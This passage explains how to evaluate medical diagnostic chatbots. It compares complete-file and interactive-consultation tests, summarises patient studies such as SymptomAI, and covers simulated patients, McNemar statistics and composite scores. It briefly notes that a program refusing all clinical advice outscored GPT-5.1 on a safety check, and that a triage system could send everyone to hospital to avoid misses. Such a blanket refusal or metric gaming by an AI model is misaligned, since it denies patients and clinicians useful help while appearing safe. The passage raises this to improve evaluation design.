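The second loss happened after the model had made a useful suggestion. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

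This failure differs from the one interactive evaluations measure, because the participant led the conversation and Bean and colleagues graded the participant's answer instead of the model's. Suppose the man with chest pain asks a chatbot whether he has pulled a muscle. If it answers only about muscles, it has failed to gather information, and asking about travel would help. But if it lists a strained muscle, a chest infection and a clot, and he remembers only the muscle, the right diagnosis was already there. More questions would not tell him which possibility is urgent and why, so the model needs to explain that.

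### Whether the tests predicted these failures

Bean and colleagues checked both kinds of test against their results. For the static test, they took 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models scored higher on these questions than their users did at naming a relevant condition in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their users did at choosing the right care in 26. But the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well their users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition.

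For the interactive test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which read the scenario, consulted the model being tested and answered the same two questions. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than the human participants. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right kind of care or none did.

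The simulation was too optimistic, and it was also of little use for identifying the scenarios that people find hard. Its results weakly predicted how often people chose the right care and showed no relationship with how often they named a relevant condition. Each model had only ten scenarios, so these estimates are imprecise and a modest relationship could have gone undetected. The optimism is less surprising, since *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers also make things too easy for AI agents by volunteering information.

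The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions and explain their suggestions better. The participants were also not ill. Someone with real chest pain knows more about it than a short text can convey and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, but may be frightened.

### Testing questions on people with symptoms

None of these three studies can show whether better questioning improves the diagnosis, because none compares different ways of asking. Lu and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues each tested a single interviewer. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to different models, but gave none of the models a better set of questions.

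Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, made that comparison. They offered a Google chatbot to users of the Fitbit app, and 13,917 people with symptoms of their own completed a conversation. The underlying model was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, but each person was randomly given one of five versions:

- an ordinary chatbot that let the user lead
- an interviewer with a fixed set of standard questions, such as where the symptom is and when it began
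- an interviewer that covered the same topics but could reword or skip questions
- an interviewer that chose its own questions and gave a list of possible diagnoses at every turn
- an interviewer that chose its own questions and gave its list only at the end

Breda and colleagues then compared the chatbot's top five diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said a health professional had given them. Doctors judged the match in 517 cases. Each of the four interviewers was significantly more accurate than the ordinary chatbot, by 27.57% on average. That figure may be in percentage points, or it may be a relative gain, which would equal about 16 percentage points.

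This is the best evidence from real patients that asking more questions improves the diagnosis. It is weaker evidence that adapting the questions to the patient helps, because a routine list worked at least roughly as well. The two versions built on standard questions included the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

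The comparison may also be biased despite randomisation, because only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a usable diagnosis, and a longer interview may have changed who finished the conversation and who reported back. The participants who reported a diagnosis resembled the rest in age and weight, but that doesn't show that the groups using each version remained comparable. Some participants may have misremembered their diagnosis. The instructions changed how the chatbot presented its answer as well as what it asked, and the ordinary version did not always end with a list of diagnoses.

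In another check, similar to a transcript exchange, Breda and colleagues gave the finished conversations to newer Gemini models, which made new diagnoses but could not ask questions. Accuracy rose only slightly. This suggests that the information in the conversations limited accuracy more than the older model's inference did, although errors in the reported diagnoses would also limit how much any model could improve.

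People seem willing to answer the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with two chatbots, without knowing which was which. They rated the chatbot that actively asked for context as more helpful and relevant than the ordinary one. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether the answers were more accurate.

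Even a willing patient may not give the model the information it asks for. One SymptomAI user began with "Fatigue". The chatbot asked how long it had lasted, whether it came and went, how bad it was and whether there were other symptoms. The user replied "Headache", and the chatbot then asked about the headache. The user had reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, but the reviewing doctor judged that the conversation never produced enough information to support that diagnosis. The chatbot's questions were reasonable, but it put several in each message and didn't return to those the user skipped.

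## How to combine static and interactive tests in one evaluation

Studies with real patients are slow and need medical supervision, so most evaluations will keep using simulated patients. An evaluator who runs the same simulated cases in four conditions can learn more than from a static and an interactive score alone. The four conditions also help explain why the two scores differ.

### Four conditions on the same cases

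Before any model sees the cases, the evaluator separates what the patient can report from the examination and test results, and fixes the reference diagnosis. Two clinicians then independently mark the discriminating findings. In *DYNAMICDX*, Li, Guo and colleagues had a second annotator mark the decisive results without seeing the first annotator's choices. The two annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.75) and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

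Splitting a case into separate findings can lose information, so the split also needs to be checked. For EviMed, *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* compared diagnoses from the original texts with diagnoses from the lists of findings. Accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points in any of the five sources. This check can't detect hindsight in the original text, because the list of findings carries over the same hindsight.

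Each model then diagnoses every case in four ways:

1. It receives the complete case file.
2. It conducts its own consultation, starting from the complaint.
3. It receives a summary of the findings from its own consultation, written by someone who doesn't know the diagnosis.
4. It receives a fixed transcript, the same one for every model, with the final diagnosis removed.

The answer format, the judge and the model's settings stay the same throughout. The table shows what each comparison measures.

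| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Complete file minus own consultation | The whole gathering loss, whatever its cause |
| Complete file minus own summary | The loss from findings the model didn't obtain |
| Own summary minus own consultation | The loss from working with a dialogue |
| Shared transcript minus own consultation | The gain from replacing the model's interview with the shared one |
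| One model against another on the shared transcript | The difference in inference from the same dialogue |

The shared transcript should come from an interviewer outside the comparison, such as a doctor, because a tested model would have the advantage of working from its own questions. The evaluator should delete any guesses and image descriptions by the interviewer. Summarizing the transcript would also remove most of the hints in the questions. This summary and a summary of the model's own consultation would then differ almost only in their findings, so the evaluator can compare the model's results on the two.

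Testing four conditions takes less time than it might seem. Johri and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations in 48 to 72 hours, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert checking. They estimated that people would need about 500 hours to play the patients and 650 hours to grade the results. An evaluator who runs 200 cases three times with each of two simulated patients needs 1,200 conversations per model.

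### What to record during the consultation

The coverage rate counts all findings equally, so the evaluator should also report what share of the discriminating findings the model obtained. In *DYNAMICDX*, GPT-5.6 Luna obtained 28.9% of the decisive results with access to the video of the patient and 19.3% without it.

*ClinVerse* (2026), a simulated clinic for training and testing medical AI, gives more credit for findings that matter more to the diagnosis and none for those the opening complaint already reveals. It also reports the share of abnormal test results that the model found, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on that figure alone because it excludes useful normal results, such as the ECG that made a heart problem less likely in the man with chest pain.

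The evaluator can also record when the model settles on a diagnosis, which may be much earlier than the turn on which it announces one. This means asking for a provisional diagnosis after every turn, in a separate call so that the answer doesn't become part of the consultation. Ling did this and found that the diagnosis was correct after three requests in 33.1% of cases, but stayed correct through the twelfth request in only 20.4%. In the other 12.7%, the model later dropped the correct diagnosis, at least for a time. Some of these changes will be chance variation between calls.

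The evaluator should also count unsafe omissions, cases in which the model leaves out a dangerous condition that the findings it has gathered haven't made unlikely. For example, the model might diagnose a strained muscle in the man with chest pain without mentioning an embolism or asking anything that would count against one. Doctors have to list the dangerous alternatives for each case in advance.

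A system's first choice can be wrong while the right diagnosis is still among its possibilities. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) describes a questioning system designed to keep severe alternative diagnoses under consideration. Its first choice was right in 66.9% of cases, but the right diagnosis was still among its possibilities in 91.8%. The system had therefore not ruled out the right disease in about three quarters of its errors.

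A model can do well on safety measures without being useful. For example, it could list twenty dangerous diseases for every patient, so the evaluator has to limit the length of the list. When Qiao and colleagues tried their safety check for treatment plans on a program that refused to give any clinical advice, the program scored 0.95, higher than GPT-5.1's 0.91. Safety results are therefore informative only when reported alongside accuracy.

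### Reading the pattern of results

Most patterns in the results have more than one explanation. The table suggests an experiment that would help to decide between them.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| High static score, low interactive score | The model misses findings, or fails to use them in a dialogue | Add a missed discriminating finding to the model's own summary |
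| Coverage rises, accuracy stays flat | The new findings don't separate the candidates, or the model doesn't use them | Have a stronger model diagnose from the old and new transcripts |
| Accuracy rises, coverage stays flat | The model finds more useful facts, or infers more from the same ones | Have the new version diagnose from the old version's transcripts |
| Static and interactive rankings differ | The models differ in interviewing skill, or the difference is chance or an effect of the simulator | Exchange transcripts in both directions, then repeat with another simulated patient |
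| Both scores are low | The model lacks knowledge, or the cases or grading are faulty | Supply only the discriminating findings, and have doctors try the same cases |

In the first pattern, the experiment is worth running only if the summary score is well below the static score. The evaluator can then add a missed finding to the summary in one run and an unimportant finding from the same case in another. The second run is necessary because any change to the text can alter the answer.

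On EviMed's skin cases, adding REFINE's verifier raised GPT-5-mini's coverage from 70.9% to 76.7%, but its accuracy went from 66.5% to 66.0%, a difference of one patient. If a stronger model diagnosed more accurately from the transcripts made with the verifier than from those made without it, the extra findings would be useful and the problem would be GPT-5-mini's inference. If it didn't, the verifier was probably prompting the wrong questions.

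With Qwen2.5-7B, the full REFINE system lowered coverage from 71.9% to 67.1% and raised accuracy from 20.0% to 28.5%. If REFINE's diagnosing roles were just as accurate when given transcripts from the plain interviews, the improvement would come from inference.

When both scores are low, a floor effect can make the gathering loss misleadingly small. On EviMed's rare diseases, Qwen2.5-3B lost only 7.5 points while GPT-5 lost 38, but Qwen2.5-3B had scored only 9.5% with the complete file. If a model still fails when given all the discriminating findings, its developer should work on its medical knowledge before its questioning.

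### Testing a loss of nine points

Before explaining a loss, the evaluator has to check that it isn't chance. Suppose a model diagnoses 140 of 200 cases correctly from the complete file and 122 in its own consultations. The loss is 18 cases, or 9 percentage points. Because the cases are the same, the evaluator can sort them by both results:

| | Right in consultation | Wrong in consultation |
|---|---|---|
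| Right with the complete file | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong with the complete file | 22 | 38 |

In 138 cases the result was the same both ways. The difference comes entirely from the other 62, which statisticians call discordant pairs. Let $b = 40$ be the number of cases right only with the complete file, $c = 22$ the number right only in consultation, and $n = 200$ the total. The loss and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample of cases to another, are

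$$G = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.09, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.039$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the loss, from about 1 to 17 points. If the evaluator treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of cases, the interval would widen to run from −0.3 to 18.3 points and include zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, recommends comparing results question by question for this reason.

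McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If the two conditions were equally difficult for the model, each of the 62 cases would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like tosses of a coin. The test measures how far the split of 40 to 22 is from even:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{18^2}{62} \approx 5.2$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the conditions made no difference. An exact version, calculated directly from the coin-toss probabilities, gives about 0.03. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact version's p-values tend to be too high, so it misses some real differences. They favour the mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed split and gives about 0.02 here. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, notes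 that researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.

The small p-value is good evidence of some loss, but the interval is too wide to show whether the loss is trivial or serious. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 4 points would take about 725 cases, if the same share were discordant.

Studies should publish all four counts, because the two accuracy scores aren't enough to calculate the interval. If 18 cases had been right only with the complete file and none only in consultation, the scores would still be 140 and 122, but the interval would run from 5 to 13 points.

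### Repeated runs and a second patient

The 22 cases that the model got right only in consultation may mean that asking questions sometimes helps, or they may be due to chance. About 22 of 200 cases would change between two runs of the same test if the runs disagreed as often as Ling's repeated runs did. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, warns that a model's scores in two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

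The evaluator should therefore run each condition several times. Comparing two runs of the same condition shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a check because the true difference is known to be zero.

With repeated runs, the calculation starts from each case. If $p_i$ is the share of correct runs with the complete file for case $i$, and $q_i$ the share in consultation, then

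$$d_i = p_i - q_i, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. The number $n$ is still 200, even with five runs per case. Five attempts at the man with chest pain are not five patients, and treating them as such makes the result look more certain than it is. Correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that ignore the repetition, according to work cited in *evalci*. The basic McNemar test no longer fits, because it needs one right or wrong answer per condition. The evaluator can use the interval instead, or draw many random samples of whole cases and see how much the loss varies, as Li, Guo and colleagues did 10,000 times.

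More runs can't correct for the way the simulated patient tends to answer. Mohamed and colleagues changed only the model that played the patient, and GPT-4o's accuracy as the doctor stayed within 2 percentage points on 100 cases. That is less than the variation in *AgentClinic*, perhaps because the simulated patients in Mohamed's study had to keep closely to the record. But 100 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

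Changing how a simulated patient behaves can matter more than changing the model that plays it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy and coverage fell as Gong and colleagues made their simulated patient more realistic, first by limiting what it disclosed and then by adding varied language and irrelevant remarks. A second simulated patient should therefore behave differently from the first, for example by giving shorter or vaguer answers.

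Two simulators can still share a fault. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients varied less than real people, and that new prompts, published personas, larger models and reasoning didn't remove the difference. If a model scores the same with both simulators, the result is less likely to depend on the quirks of one, but it may not hold for real patients. Having people play the patient in a small sample of cases would be a better check.

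### The trouble with a single score

People choosing a model often want a single score. Rao, Esmail and colleagues offer one, called PrIME-LLM, in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026). They tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette unfolds in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous topics. The model never has to ask for a finding, so the score doesn't measure information gathering.

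The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. But an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no wrong one, so a list with four of five correct diseases failed just as a blank one did. In a statistical model of accuracy, differential questions scored about 21 points lower than final diagnosis questions, which is a large gap but much smaller than the failure rates suggest. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning modes off, so the newer models might do better in normal use.

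To calculate PrIME-LLM, they plot a model's accuracy in the five areas along five axes, join the points into a pentagon, and divide its area by that of a perfect model's pentagon. With equally spaced axes and accuracies $r_1$ to $r_5$, this gives

$$P = \frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}$$

A model with an accuracy of 0.8 in every area gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.8², or 0.64. Squaring probably explains most of the wider separation between models that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage of the score. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring the accuracies would give 0.66 to 0.81. Accuracy and PrIME-LLM also rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98).

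Rao and colleagues chose the plot's area as the score to reward balanced ability, but the area doesn't always do so. Suppose a model scores 1 in three domains and 0.5 in the other two, which also averages 0.8. If the two weak domains are next to each other on the plot, its overall score is 0.65, slightly more than the balanced model's. If they are apart, its overall score is 0.60. The score therefore depends on the order of the axes, which is arbitrary. In the order Rao and colleagues list them, the two domains where models were weakest, differentials and tests, are next to each other.

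A plain average of static and interactive scores avoids that problem but hides the difference the evaluation is meant to measure. In Ravenda and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Luna averages 65.7% and GLM 5.3 Flash 67.1%, but Luna is 4.2 points better with the complete file and GLM is 7.0 points better in consultation. The ranking also depends on the weights, since Luna comes first only if the static score counts for more than 62.5% of the total.

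Averaging also lets a model make up for missing dangerous conditions by naming more of the rare diseases. An evaluator can prevent this by setting a limit for each important measure, such as a maximum rate of unsafe omissions, and comparing only the models that meet every limit. Qiao and colleagues calculate an overall score for *MedConsultBench* but advise against choosing a system on that score alone.

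### Matching the test to the use

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses of AI into five clinician-checked categories, including decision support, writing clinical notes and communicating with patients. Diagnosis comes under decision support, but two diagnostic tools can need different tests.

A doctor who wants a second opinion on a finished record gives the model all the available information at once. The result depends mainly on inference, so the complete-file condition is the closest match. The evaluator should use unedited records, because edited vignettes may be easier. Real records also have gaps, so a useful further test is to delete a finding that helps distinguish between diagnoses from some of the records and check whether the model notices.

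Information gathering matters more when a model takes a history before an appointment. Ravenda and colleagues say that the model's questions then determine what evidence will ever be available. This is slightly overstated if a doctor sees the patient afterwards and can ask again, but a busy doctor may not repeat the whole interview. The model's own diagnosis is less important than the information it passes on. The most useful measures are the share of discriminating findings it obtains and how accurately doctors, or one fixed model, can diagnose from its summary. A model that does well on these measures could be a good choice even if its static score is modest.

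A system that decides how urgently patients need care has to gather information and recognise danger, but it may not need to name the exact disease. If it sends the man with chest pain to hospital for a possible clot or heart attack, it has done its job, although a strict diagnostic test might mark the answer wrong. An evaluation of such a system should therefore give more weight to unsafe omissions and stopping too early than to diagnostic accuracy. It must also record how many healthy people the system sends to hospital, since a system that sends everyone would never miss an emergency.

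A chatbot that people consult without a doctor has to ask the right questions, draw the right conclusion and explain it. The four conditions test the first two tasks. Testing the explanation requires a trial with people that records what they believe is wrong with them after the conversation and what they decide to do.
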